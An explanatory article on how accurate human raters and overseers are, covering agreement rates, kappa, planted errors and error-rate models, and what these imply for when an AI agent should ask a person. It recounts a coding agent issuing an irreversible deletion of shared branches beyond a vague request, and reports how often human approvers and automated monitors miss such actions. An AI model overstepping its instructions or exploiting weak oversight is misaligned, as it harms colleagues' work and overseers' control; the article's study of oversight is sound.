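# Error rates of human raters and overseers, and what they imply for when an AI system should ask a human

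## What does it mean for an AI system to ask a human, and why does the human's error rate matter?

AI systems now carry out tasks as well as answer questions. A coding agent, for instance, is a program built on a language model that edits files and runs commands for a programmer, choosing most of the steps itself. Such a system regularly does not know enough to continue, because the instruction was vague or the next step could do damage. The usual remedy is to have it ask a person, which helps only if the person gives a good answer. People often answer badly because they misread the question or click through it. They also disagree with each other, and some contradict answers they gave a few months earlier. Researchers have measured how often this happens, and the results bear on when a system should ask at all.

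Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case that illustrates most of the points in this section. A user asked Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work within a software project, and programmers keep some on their own machines and share others through a server. The agent listed the branches on the server, picked out those whose names fitted a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic thinks a safety check should block that command because the request was vague, nobody can undo the deletion, and the user may have meant only the local branches. The question is what the agent should do once it has written the command but not yet run it.

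### Act, hold back or ask

An AI system deciding what to do with shared branches in a code repository can delete them, leave them alone, or ask someone. Software faced this kind of choice before language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. LookOut estimated from a message's text how likely the user was to want an appointment, and weighed that probability against the possible benefits and harms of stepping in. It did nothing if the probability was low, asked if it was in between, and opened the calendar and filled in the details if it was high. A wrong guess by LookOut wasted a few seconds of the user's time, but a wrong guess about a shared branch can destroy a week of a colleague's work, so the same reasoning leads to more caution.

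Recent agent designs keep the three options. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for messages from agents to people, has the agent continue, halt or ask a human. The agent asks when its confidence in its next action falls below a set level, when the action is irreversible, or when the agent is stuck in a loop. Under these rules, the branch deletion needs approval however confident the agent is, because the deletion can't be undone.

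An agent can hold back to different degrees. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, includes an example similar to the branch case, in which a user asks an assistant to clean up an inbox by unsubscribing from newsletters and deleting old promotional emails. OpenAI's preferred response is to show the list of newsletters first, archive the emails instead of deleting them, and check that this suits the user. The coding agent could likewise save a copy of each branch before removing it. Making a step reversible reduces the harm from both the agent's and the human's mistakes, and sometimes makes it unnecessary to ask.

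When an agent asks a person, it can defer, which hands over the whole decision, or it can send a query, which requests a single judgement or approval that the agent then uses in its own decision. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the difference can be, using a task with four possible answers in which two yes-or-no facts together determine the right one. The machine can see one fact and the human expert can see the other. Either the machine or the expert alone is right half the time, and no rule for passing cases between them improves on that. A machine that gets the missing fact from the expert and combines it with its own is right every time. In the branches example, the agent can see on the server when each branch last changed, while the user may know that a colleague on leave intends to come back to one of them. "Does anyone still need the payments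 branch, last changed in March?" makes better use of both pieces of knowledge than "Should I delete these?"

According to *Designing for Doubt* (2026), an approval request should name the specific action and its key details, rather than ask a generic "are you sure?", so that the user authorizes something concrete.

Even a well-worded question takes time and interrupts the person who answers it. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one busy person. It assigns penalties for delay, the agent's own search for the answer, the interruption and the time the person spends replying. In simulations, a policy that accounts for how the agents' questions delay one another reduces the total penalty by 18 to 31 percent on average, compared with three standard rules for when to ask. Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that the person always answers correctly,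 so that they can study timing separately from reliability. That is a sensible way to study timing, but it excludes the case in which the agent asks, waits an hour, and is mistakenly told to go ahead with an action that destroys a colleague's work.

### Who answers, and about what

The person an AI system asks may be the user who gave the instruction, an expert trained in the subject, or an overseer, who reviews the system's work or actions and can stop or correct them. It may also be a rater, who is paid to label, compare or score AI outputs (many papers write "annotator" or "labeler"). The roles overlap, so a programmer who approves Claude Code's commands one by one is both user and overseer.

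Some of the agent's questions are about facts, such as whether anyone has changed this branch since June, and the agent can often look these up itself. Others are about the quality of work, such as whether the code on the branch is good enough to keep, or about harm, such as whether the deletion would hurt anyone. Others are about what the user wants, such as whether "old branches" included the ones on the server. In an article on trustworthy agents, Anthropic distinguishes gaps that an agent can close by research from matters of preference or intent "that only the user can settle", and admits that it is hard to teach a model to tell the two apart.

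On that last kind of question, nobody is better informed than the user. If the user replies "I only meant the ones on my laptop", nobody else can mark the reply as wrong. Users do misspeak and change their minds, but a bystander who thinks the user should have wanted the server tidied too has not found an error. A rater who judges a stranger's prompt has no comparable standing. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for a rater's judgement. It may extend the designers' judgement to cases they have no time for, provide evidence about some fact (including what a community thinks), or carry authority of its own, roughly as a vote does. Coyne finds it implausible that a lone rater has such authority just by holding the job, though a representative group might acquire it if the designers agreed to be bound by its judgement. So the value of a single rater's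 answer depends mostly on how reliably it matches the facts or what the designers would have said.

The user's authority also has limits. In the running example, the branches sit on a shared server. The user can settle what the user wants, but their answer about whether a colleague still needs a branch is only evidence, and they may be badly informed. Many real approval prompts mix the two questions, and a quick "yes" may answer only one of them.

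### Agreement, self-consistency and accuracy

Discussions of human reliability tend to conflate three quantities that researchers measure differently. Suppose two programmers each mark which of the same twenty branches are safe to delete. Their agreement rate is the share of branches on which they give the same answer. If one of them goes through the list again two months later, that person's self-consistency is the share of answers that stay the same. A programmer's accuracy is the share of branches marked correctly, judged by waiting to see which ones somebody turns out to need. Only accuracy requires a known right answer, and nobody has one for much of what AI systems ask about. This is a large part of why researchers report agreement so often.

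Raters can agree with each other and give consistent answers over time, yet still be wrong. Two programmers who both wrongly believe that the server holds only backups will agree on every branch, give the same answers in two months, and be wrong each time it matters. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates labeling errors that arise from an item that is hard for everyone, from a person's lasting habits or gaps in knowledge, and from a passing lapse such as tiredness. In one of its illustrations, two people each judge twice whether Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, which is true. One says "true" both times, while the other says "true" and then "false". They agree in the first round and disagree in the second, although neither person's knowledge has changed.

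Lapses also occur among careful people and on hard questions. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert reader divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's role in the story, choosing from seven options. When the same reader repeated the exercise months later, they divided the texts in much the same places but labeled the segments differently in all three myths. With one person and three texts, the study shows that a single rater can be inconsistent, but not how common the problem is.

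A rater may be very consistent while judging something other than what the designers had in mind. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative".

Overseers can also agree by chance. If two overseers each approve 90 percent of requests at random, without reading them, they will give the same answer 82 percent of the time. Many studies therefore report kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, which is what these two overseers would score. Working out how well an agreement rate reflects accuracy requires a separate calculation with its own assumptions.

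### Catching a bad deletion

When bad actions are rare, an overseer can have high accuracy without stopping any of them. Suppose an agent proposes 100 deletions over a year, and 10 of them would destroy work that someone needs. An overseer stops 6 of those 10 and 9 of the 90 harmless ones. The overseer's catch rate, the share of bad actions stopped, is 60 percent, so the miss rate is 40 percent. The false alarm rate, the share of good actions wrongly stopped, is 10 percent. Overall, this overseer makes the right call 87 times in 100. A colleague who approves everything unread makes the right call 90 times in 100 but has a catch rate of zero.

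Lowering one error rate tends to raise the other, since an overseer can catch more bad actions by refusing more actions overall. Anthropic's figures for the automated checker that can stand in for the human approver in Claude Code show this trade-off. A fast first filter missed 6.6 percent of a small set of real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary ones. A slower second check of the flagged actions cut false alarms to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent. Human overseers face the same trade-off, usually without knowing their own error rates.

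A person's catch rate is hard to measure in ordinary work because nobody knows in advance which actions are bad. Claude Code's users accept 93 percent of permission prompts, according to the same article, but that isn't a measure of their catch rate, since most of the commands are harmless and deserve approval. Researchers therefore insert a deliberate mistake, called a planted error, and see who stops it. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor tested 1,053 paid testers by replacing one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6 percent of them blocked it.

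### Where the agreement figures come from

Catch rates of that kind are fairly scarce. Most published figures on human agreement about AI outputs come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. In Coyne's description, raters first rank several answers to the same prompt. If more than one rater ranked an answer, the developers combine the rankings, for instance by majority. They then train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer, and adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The rankings are a form of preference data, which records which of two or more answers a person judged better. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer need only be better than the alternatives, and all of them may be wrong. Without an answer key, developers often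 check whether raters agree with each other or with themselves. According to Coyne, when OpenAI hired raters for InstructGPT, an early model trained this way, agreement with the researchers below 75 percent counted against an applicant.

Coyne calls agreement between raters in this literature "frequently low". Two people comparing the same pair of answers typically agree 60 to 75 percent of the time, while choosing at random would produce 50 percent agreement. That looks discouraging for the agent with its list of branches. If it stops work, interrupts someone and waits for a reply, the reply may not be worth the wait, because people apparently struggle to agree on which of two paragraphs is better.

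Asking a human may well be worth the delay. The raters mostly compared answers to strangers' prompts, where near ties are common and little depends on the result, while the agent wants to ask a particular user what that user meant. Even a mediocre answer can be worth an hour's delay if it sometimes prevents an irreparable loss. But the testers who were asked to approve a dangerous command had a clear case and the power to stop it, and about six in seven approved it.

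## What does an agreement rate say about accuracy?

Agreement rates of 60 to 75 percent are only indirect evidence of the accuracy of a person an AI system might ask. A short calculation converts agreement into accuracy if the raters' mistakes are independent. In practice they usually aren't independent, which tends to make people look more accurate than they are, so it is safest to treat the converted figure as a ceiling.

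### Two raters and a yes-or-no question

Suppose two raters answer the same yes-or-no questions, such as "is this command safe to run?", and every question has a right answer. Each rater is right with probability p on every question, and one rater's mistakes have nothing to do with the other's. Both are right with probability p². Both are wrong with probability (1−p)², and then they also agree, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. The agreement rate A is therefore

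A = p² + (1−p)²

and solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2A−1)) / 2

An agreement rate of 70 percent implies an accuracy of about 82 percent. The equation also has a second solution, 18 percent, because two raters who are usually wrong agree as often as two who are usually right. Choosing the higher figure assumes that the raters are right more than half the time.

| Agreement rate | Accuracy by the formula | Highest possible average accuracy | Kappa, if both answers are equally common |
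|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72.4% | 80.0% | 0.20 |
| 63% | 75.5% | 81.5% | 0.26 |
| 70% | 81.6% | 85.0% | 0.40 |
| 75% | 85.4% | 87.5% | 0.50 |
| 77.3% | 86.9% | 88.7% | 0.55 |

Agreement of 63 percent sounds barely better than chance, yet it could come from raters who are right three times in four.

The figures in the third column hold whether or not the raters' errors are independent. When two people give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 30 questions in 100, their 200 answers include at least 30 mistakes, so their average accuracy can't exceed 85 percent. *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation* (2013) applies a similar bound, due to Smyth, to people marking up images, where nobody has the correct markings.

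Questions with more than two options need a more general formula. Lehner (2015), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Automated Classification Systems Using Only Expert Ratings*, derives one by assuming that all the wrong answers are equally likely. With N options, A = p² + (1−p)²/(N−1). Two raters who are both wrong will often choose different wrong answers, so a given agreement rate implies higher accuracy than it would with two options. In Lehner's worked example, four raters sort cases into four categories and any two of them agree a third of the time, which implies that each is right half the time, twice the rate of guessing.

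### Why the formula gives a ceiling

The formula assumes that every question is equally hard. Suppose instead that raters are right 95 percent of the time on half the questions and guess at random between two answers on the other half. They agree on 90.5 percent of the easy questions and 50 percent of the hard ones, or about 70 percent overall. For that agreement rate, the formula gives an accuracy of 82 percent, but the true figure is 72.5 percent.

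The error always goes in this direction. If m is the raters' average accuracy and V is the variance of their accuracy from question to question, then

2A − 1 = (2m − 1)² + 4V

The formula leaves out V, so it attributes all the agreement to accuracy. If difficulty varies at all, V is positive and the formula's estimate of accuracy is too high. Anything else that makes two people tend to go wrong on the same questions has the same effect.

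In practice, questions do vary in difficulty. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test built from riddles of many cultures, human raters disagreed more often on the answers that also divided two AI judges. How much this matters depends on how widely the difficulty varies. Lehner simulated cases that differed in difficulty and raters who differed in skill, with some mistakes more tempting than others. The raters were right 60 percent of the time on average, and the formula estimated 64 percent, a much smaller error than in the coin-flip example.

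Differences in skill between raters have the opposite effect, making the formula underestimate their average accuracy. If one rater is right 95 percent of the time and the other 65 percent, with independent errors, they agree on 63.5 percent of questions. The formula then gives an accuracy of 76 percent, but their true average is 80 percent. So the formula doesn't give a strict upper limit for two particular people of unequal skill, although the discrepancy shrinks when the agreement rate comes from many pairs drawn from a large pool. Lehner found this discrepancy small compared with the effects of uneven difficulty and tempting errors.

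Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, prove a looser ceiling from a weaker assumption. They assume only that a rater is at least as likely as usual to be right on a question that a colleague got right. For equally accurate raters, accuracy then can't exceed the square root of the agreement rate, or 84 percent when agreement is 70 percent. This ceiling is looser because it ignores cases in which both raters give the same wrong answer. They wanted to find out whether a model classifies text better than people do when people supply the only answer key, and a cautious ceiling on human accuracy is enough for that.

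### Why agreement sets no useful floor

Two raters who agree on 70 percent of questions could both be wrong every time they agree. Their average accuracy would then be 15 percent, because one of them is still right whenever they disagree. Nobody expects raters to be that bad, but ruling it out requires an assumption about their mistakes.

Xu and colleagues show that the agreement rate is a lower bound on accuracy if, when one rater gets a question wrong, the other is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the same wrong one. Under that assumption, 70 percent agreement would guarantee at least 70 percent accuracy. The assumption fails on questions with a tempting wrong answer. Suppose raters are right 95 percent of the time on four-fifths of questions, but the remaining fifth have a tempting wrong answer that only one rater in ten avoids. The raters would agree on 89 percent of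 questions, and the formula would put their accuracy at 94 percent, when it is actually 78 percent.

Raters can make the same mistakes for several reasons, including the material and their training. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, recall a project in which annotators marking the names in a set of texts tended to overlook the same hard-to-spot ones. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, point out that clinicians taught in similar ways are likely to misdiagnose the same patients.

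Instructions can also lead raters to make the same mistakes, which is a problem because project managers often rewrite instructions to raise agreement. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell the story of a university team that sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The team worked hard to get its raters to agree, and it succeeded. But its scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos*, a show of domestic mishaps, in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The raters had applied the rules consistently, but few viewers would have accepted the result.

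How often raters share an error depends on each rater's error rate and on how correlated their errors are. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the example of two checkers, one that wrongly accepts 10 percent of false claims and one that wrongly accepts 5 percent. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 0.5 percent of the time. If the better checker errs only where the worse one does, the figure is 5 percent, ten times as high, even though each checker's accuracy is unchanged.

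Gorbett and colleagues studied pairs of AI models using claims with known answers. In the worst case, 37 percent of the claims that both models accepted were false. Correlated errors also limit how much evidence a larger panel can add. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten AI judges comparing pairs of answers supplied about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. Neither figure applies directly to people, whose errors may overlap more or less than those of models, but the effect of that overlap is calculated the same way for both.

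Contradictory answers reveal some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave each model a claim and, separately, its opposite, for instance that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and two models that both do this share an error. A designer could test human raters in the same way, by asking at different times whether a command is safe and whether it is dangerous. The test misses errors that a rater makes consistently, and a well-trained rater's remaining errors are likely to be of that kind.

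### Kappa, and what happens when one answer is rare

Kappa compares the agreement rate A with C, the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Cohen's version, the usual one for two raters, calculates C from how often each rater gives each answer. If both say "yes" half the time, they would agree on half the questions by chance, so C is 0.5 and kappa is 2A−1. Agreement of 63 percent gives a kappa of 0.26.

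Under the assumptions of the two-rater formula, with balanced answers, kappa is 2A−1, which equals (2p−1)². Because of the squaring, kappa can be low even when accuracy is moderate. Raters who are right 75.5 percent of the time are about halfway between guessing and perfection, but their kappa is only about a quarter. That counts as "fair" agreement on a widely used scale from 1977, which the data-labeling company Scale AI reproduces in a guide. Lehner gives 0.7 as the usual threshold for treating expert ratings as reliable, and raters would need to be right almost 92 percent of the time to reach it. A low kappa is therefore weak evidence that a person's answer is worthless.

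Kappa is harder to interpret when one answer is rare, as "dangerous" is when raters label an agent's commands. Suppose two raters each mark 95 of 100 commands as safe, and they agree on 90. By chance, they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5 percent. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about −0.05, which means they agree slightly less often than chance would predict. Passonneau and Carpenter use this example and describe the raters as 90 percent accurate, but the 90 percent in their calculation is the agreement rate.

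For *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla, two raters each approved 95.0 percent of the question-and-answer pairs they checked. They agreed on 90.4 percent, but kappa was −0.011. Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and near-zero kappa a paradox.

The near-zero kappa is less strange when we look at the commands the raters flagged. In the example with 100 commands, each rater flagged five, and the ten disagreements mean that they never flagged the same one. They agreed only on the 90 commands that both let through. A designer who wants to know whether overseers recognize the same dangers should take the near-zero kappa seriously, but it doesn't show which rater is wrong. One rater may have found all five dangerous commands while the other found none and raised five false alarms.

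Kappa also changes with the mix of items, even when the raters' skill stays the same. Two raters who make independent errors and are right 90 percent of the time on both dangerous and safe commands will agree on 82 percent of commands whatever the mix. Their kappa is 0.64 if half the commands are dangerous, but 0.25 if one in twenty is. Comparing kappas from two datasets can therefore be misleading unless the answers are about equally skewed in both. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes skewed answers as common in safety evaluations, so it also reports the plain agreement rate.

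Some researchers switch to Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.894 for the Bangla data. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cautions against treating AC1 as a corrected version of kappa. All of these measures rely on a model of how people would answer if they had nothing to go on, and AC1 uses a different model from kappa. Krippendorff's alpha, another common measure, estimates chance agreement from everyone's pooled answers. It can handle more than two raters, missing ratings and ordered scales, but it has the same problem with rare answers.

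### Measuring accuracy with known answers

Correcting an agreement rate for chance doesn't account for mistakes that raters share, so measuring accuracy requires some other source of right answers. The simplest method is to mix questions with known answers into a rater's ordinary work and count how many the rater gets right. This assumes that the answer key is correct, that the test questions are as hard as the rest, and that the rater can't tell them apart.

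Each assumption can fail. Questions with undisputed answers tend to be easy, so the test may overstate the rater's accuracy. The answer key also often comes from people, who can be wrong. Scale AI, for example, uses "golden" tasks that experts have rated. If 5 percent of the key's answers are wrong, and these mistakes are unrelated to the rater's, a rater who is right 90 percent of the time will score 86 percent. If the expert and the rater share a misconception, the score will be too high instead.

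Small tests are also imprecise. A rater who gets 80 of 100 questions right may have a true accuracy from about 72 to 88 percent. Estimates are far less precise for rare dangers. If five of 100 test commands are dangerous and an overseer stops four of them, the true catch rate could be below 30 percent or above 99 percent.

Planted errors are one kind of known-answer item. A designer can plant as many as the test needs, which solves the problem of errors being rare, but overseers who see a mistake every few minutes may learn to expect them. Unless the test also includes work known to be good, it can't measure the false alarm rate, and an overseer who rejects everything gets a perfect score.

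The planted errors must also resemble real ones, because a crude mistake is easier to catch than the fluent, plausible kind an AI system may make on its own. In *How to Correctly Make Mistakes* (2026), which builds videos of people going wrong in the middle of a task, raters judged whether each mistake was one a person might make and how easy it was to overlook. Agreement was expected to be lower on those two questions than on whether the mistake was an error at all. A designer can therefore be confident that a planted error is an error without knowing how representative it is.

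### Asking an expert to settle it

In expert adjudication, someone better informed decides the right answer after the raters have given theirs. This works if the expert is more accurate than the raters, judges independently and looks at a fair sample of the items. Group discussion is a doubtful substitute for expertise. Lehner, citing earlier research, notes that a team's judgement is often little better than that of a member picked at random.

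To save money, projects often send the expert only the items on which raters disagreed. Even an infallible expert would then miss every item on which the raters gave the same wrong answer. In the coin-flip example, these items make up about 13 percent of all questions and 18 percent of the questions on which the raters agree.

In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025), reviewers re-examined 46 records on which o3-mini, GPT-4o or both had disagreed with the human labels. They found that the annotators were wrong in 10 of the 35 cases counted as errors by o3-mini and 13 of the 31 counted as errors by GPT-4o. The study acknowledges that annotators may also have erred where the models agreed with them. Checking a random sample of those agreements would have shown how often this happened.

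Medical researchers have a method for estimating how many cases two reviewers both missed. Walter and Irwig describe its use in breast cancer screening, where doctors compare the cases found by X-ray with those found by physical examination. Suppose two overseers separately review the same deletions. One stops six bad ones, the other stops five, and three are on both lists. The first overseer caught three of the second's five, or 60 percent. If the first overseer's six are also 60 percent of all the bad deletions, there were about ten. This assumes that neither overseer raised false alarms and that a bad deletion caught by one was no more likely to be caught by the other. If some bad deletions are obvious and others nearly invisible, both overseers will stop the obvious ones, so their lists will overlap more and the method will underestimate how many they both missed.

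### Inferring error rates from overlapping labels

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, introduced a method that estimates the right answers and each rater's error rates together. They developed it for patient records, and their data included five anaesthetists who judged the same patients' fitness for surgery. They assume that each item has a hidden true answer, and that each rater has a fixed probability of giving each possible response for each true answer. A rater may, for instance, catch most harmful items but also flag many safe ones.

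The calculation starts with a provisional answer for each item, such as the most common label. It estimates each rater's error rates by comparing their labels with those answers, then uses the error rates to revise the answers, giving more weight to labels from raters who seem informative. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing appreciably.

Passonneau and Carpenter work through an example of the revising step, recast here in terms of harm. Twenty percent of items are harmful. Rater 1 flags 75 percent of harmful items and 40 percent of safe ones, rater 2 flags 65 and 30 percent, and rater 3 flags 90 and 20 percent. The first two flag an item and the third passes it. The chance that an item is harmful and gets these labels is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10, or 0.00975. The chance that it is safe and gets them is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80, or 0.0768. The item therefore has only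 an 11 percent chance of being harmful. Although two of the three raters flagged it, those two often flag safe items, and the third rarely misses a harmful one.

The method generally needs at least three raters. When two raters answer yes-or-no questions, the frequencies of the four possible answer combinations give three independent numbers, but there are five unknowns: each rater's miss rate and false alarm rate, and the share of items that are harmful. With three raters, there are seven independent numbers and seven unknowns. The two-rater formula at the start of this section avoids the shortage only by assuming that both raters are equally accurate and that their accuracy is the same on harmful and harmless items.

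Walter and Irwig apply the model to three radiologists who read chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for signs of thickening around the lungs. Any two of the radiologists agreed on 93 to 96 percent of the men. The model estimates that about 5 percent of the men had the condition, and that the radiologists missed 24, 36 and 25 percent of those cases. These miss rates are rough, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points, because few men had the condition. Even so, the high agreement came mostly from men without the condition and revealed little about how many cases the radiologists missed.

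Like the simple formula, the basic model assumes that raters err independently once the true answer is fixed. If they share mistakes, the model underestimates their error rates because it treats their agreement as evidence of skill. Walter and Irwig warn that a rater can also look less skilled than the others only because the others make the same errors. Testing the independence assumption requires a fourth rater, since three provide no spare data. If too many raters are systematically wrong, the model can't be used to distinguish correct answers from errors.

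The method also needs many raters to label the same items. Passonneau and Carpenter collected up to 25 labels per sentence from 228 online workers, who identified the senses in which 45 words were used. For 42 of the words, the model assigned at least 80 percent of its labels a probability above 99 percent, even though trained annotators had often agreed poorly on the same words. Those probabilities are only as reliable as the model, which did not account for differences in difficulty between sentences. Passonneau and Carpenter acknowledge that including these differences would have made the estimates of rater accuracy less certain.

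Applying the method to preference data requires the further assumption that each comparison has a hidden true preference. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) make this assumption in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, where they use a version of the method to train language models. They describe the true preference as a statistical summary of conflicting views, which need not be the one correct answer, but the calculation still scores each rater against it. If most raters like short answers and a few like long ones, the few will be scored as unreliable, even if they reported their own preference correctly every time.

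## How often do people agree on which AI answer is better?

In most studies, people agree on which of two AI answers is better 60 to 75 percent of the time, but the full range is 54 to 81 percent. Much of that spread comes from how researchers picked the raters, how they handled ties, and whether they excluded disputed pairs.

### The early figures

Agreement rates are usually compared with those from an OpenAI project on summarization. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) hired people to choose the better of two short summaries of a Reddit post. They trained these raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest. Excluding comparisons on which anyone was indifferent, raters agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time and with each other 72 percent. The researchers, who had defined what made a summary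 good, agreed among themselves 73 percent of the time.

An earlier project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), reported much lower agreement between its authors and their raters, at 44 percent on one task and 38 percent on another. But those raters picked the best of several outputs, and chance agreement is lower with more options.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors, all of whom had passed a screening test, ranked four to nine answers to each prompt for InstructGPT. They agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. A second group from the same vendors, which took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3 percent of the time.

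Anthropic's researchers found lower agreement with their crowdworkers, about 63 percent on roughly 320 comparisons. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) chose crowdworkers for the quality of their writing and didn't filter them on agreement. The data excluded ties and the weakest preferences, so indifferent crowdworkers don't explain the result. Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was unusually hard, because their trained preference model also scored several points lower on it than on the full test set.

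In *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), one crowdworker's choice matched the majority choice of three others 66 percent of the time, with no option to answer "tie". This figure overstates how often two individuals agree, because a majority is steadier than any one of its members. If errors are independent and all pairs of answers are equally hard to judge, it corresponds to about 62 percent agreement between two people.

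Agreement also depends on what raters are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 69 percent of the time on which answer was more helpful and 67 percent on which was safer. They agreed 62 percent of the time in other comparisons that asked for a single overall preference. To choose an overall preference, each rater has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety, and raters may weigh the two differently even if they see the same strengths and weaknesses in both answers.

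### What ties do to the number

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), 58 judges, mostly graduate students, compared chatbots' answers and could call a tie. On the opening question of each conversation, two judges gave the same verdict 63 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. With ties excluded, they agreed 81 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance.

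The first figure is based on 721 votes and the second on 479, because the second excludes the third of votes where at least one judge called a tie. These figures imply that the two judges chose opposite answers in only about 13 percent of all cases. In roughly two-thirds of the disagreements, one judge preferred an answer and the other called a tie.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had people in a graduate computer science course relabel 720 comparisons from Anthropic's data, with two people labeling each comparison. Raters could also choose "no preference". The two raters gave the same label 59 percent of the time and preferred opposite AI answers 19 percent of the time. In the remaining 22 percent, exactly one of them had no preference. Since a fifth of all labels were "no preference", both raters must have chosen it on about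 9 percent of comparisons. When both raters preferred one of the AI answers, they therefore agreed about 72 percent of the time, much like OpenAI's raters five years earlier.

A study that forbids ties gets an agreement rate between these two, because a rater who sees no difference has to guess. If the graduate students in the MT-Bench study had been unable to call a tie, and the third of cases with a tie vote had become coin flips, their agreement would have been about 70 percent, instead of 63 or 81, without any change in how well they judged.

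### Newer datasets and the labels they leave out

Recent figures come from a few sources. Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that, as of 2026, nobody has released an open model together with its full human preference data and the methods for collecting it. He names NVIDIA's HelpSteer series as the largest recent human datasets. Huang and colleagues found very few public datasets with several labels per comparison.

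The HelpSteer datasets have very high published agreement, but most of it appears only after filtering. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five people rated each pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The paper measures agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size, so a −3 against a 3 counts 36 times as heavily as a 2 against a 3.

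This kappa was 0.489 on the raw labels. Wang and colleagues then kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the tenth of pairs where even those labels were more than two points apart. This raised kappa to 0.843. They also dropped pairs whose average rounded to zero, which made up 22 percent of the sample, and kappa rose to 0.878.

Keeping only the most similar labels would raise agreement even among people who answered at random. If five people each choose between two answers by flipping a coin, at least three must choose the same one, so the three most similar labels always agree. The effect is weaker on a six-point scale, but it remains. For example, a pair rated −2, −1, 2, 2 and 3 enters the dataset as three nearly identical votes for the second answer, although two of the five raters preferred the first.

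Developers reasonably filter labels to get clear examples for training a reward model, but filtering doesn't always help. Stiennon and colleagues found that their own attempts to filter data generally made the reward model less accurate. The kappa of 0.878 describes only the labels kept after filtering, but an AI system that asks one person a question gets an unfiltered answer.

The same caution applies to the rest of the series. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), where raters scored each answer separately, kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the researchers removed untrusted raters and kept the three closest scores. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied a similar filter to labels from more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions, and reported a kappa of 0.890 on the 40,476 pairs that remained. They attribute this agreement to strict recruitment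 and quality control as well as filtering, but the filtered figure alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, analyzed the individual raters' labels in two datasets. The weighted kappa was 0.268 on MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each. It was 0.389 on HelpSteer2, where they inferred each person's preference from the gap between two helpfulness scores. They counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. By that definition, 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2 diverged.

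Weighted kappas are hard to translate into a rate of choosing the same answer because they weight disagreements by distance on the rating scale. Slight preferences for opposite answers (−1 and 1) are two points apart, as are a slight and a strong preference for the same answer (1 and 3).

Two datasets from June 2026 involve AI agents and more specialized judgements. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), people compared 1,350 pairs of agents' responses for how they handled private information. They agreed on the better response 78.1 percent of the time (kappa 0.606). For *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters judged each of 400 pairs of replies by AI caregivers in conversations about dementia care (kappa 0.52). Neither result suggests that people now agree much more than OpenAI's raters did in 2020.

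| Source | Who judged | Selection and treatment of ties | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Raters with researchers; researchers with each other; raters with each other | Trained and monitored raters; no ties | 77%; 73%; 72% |
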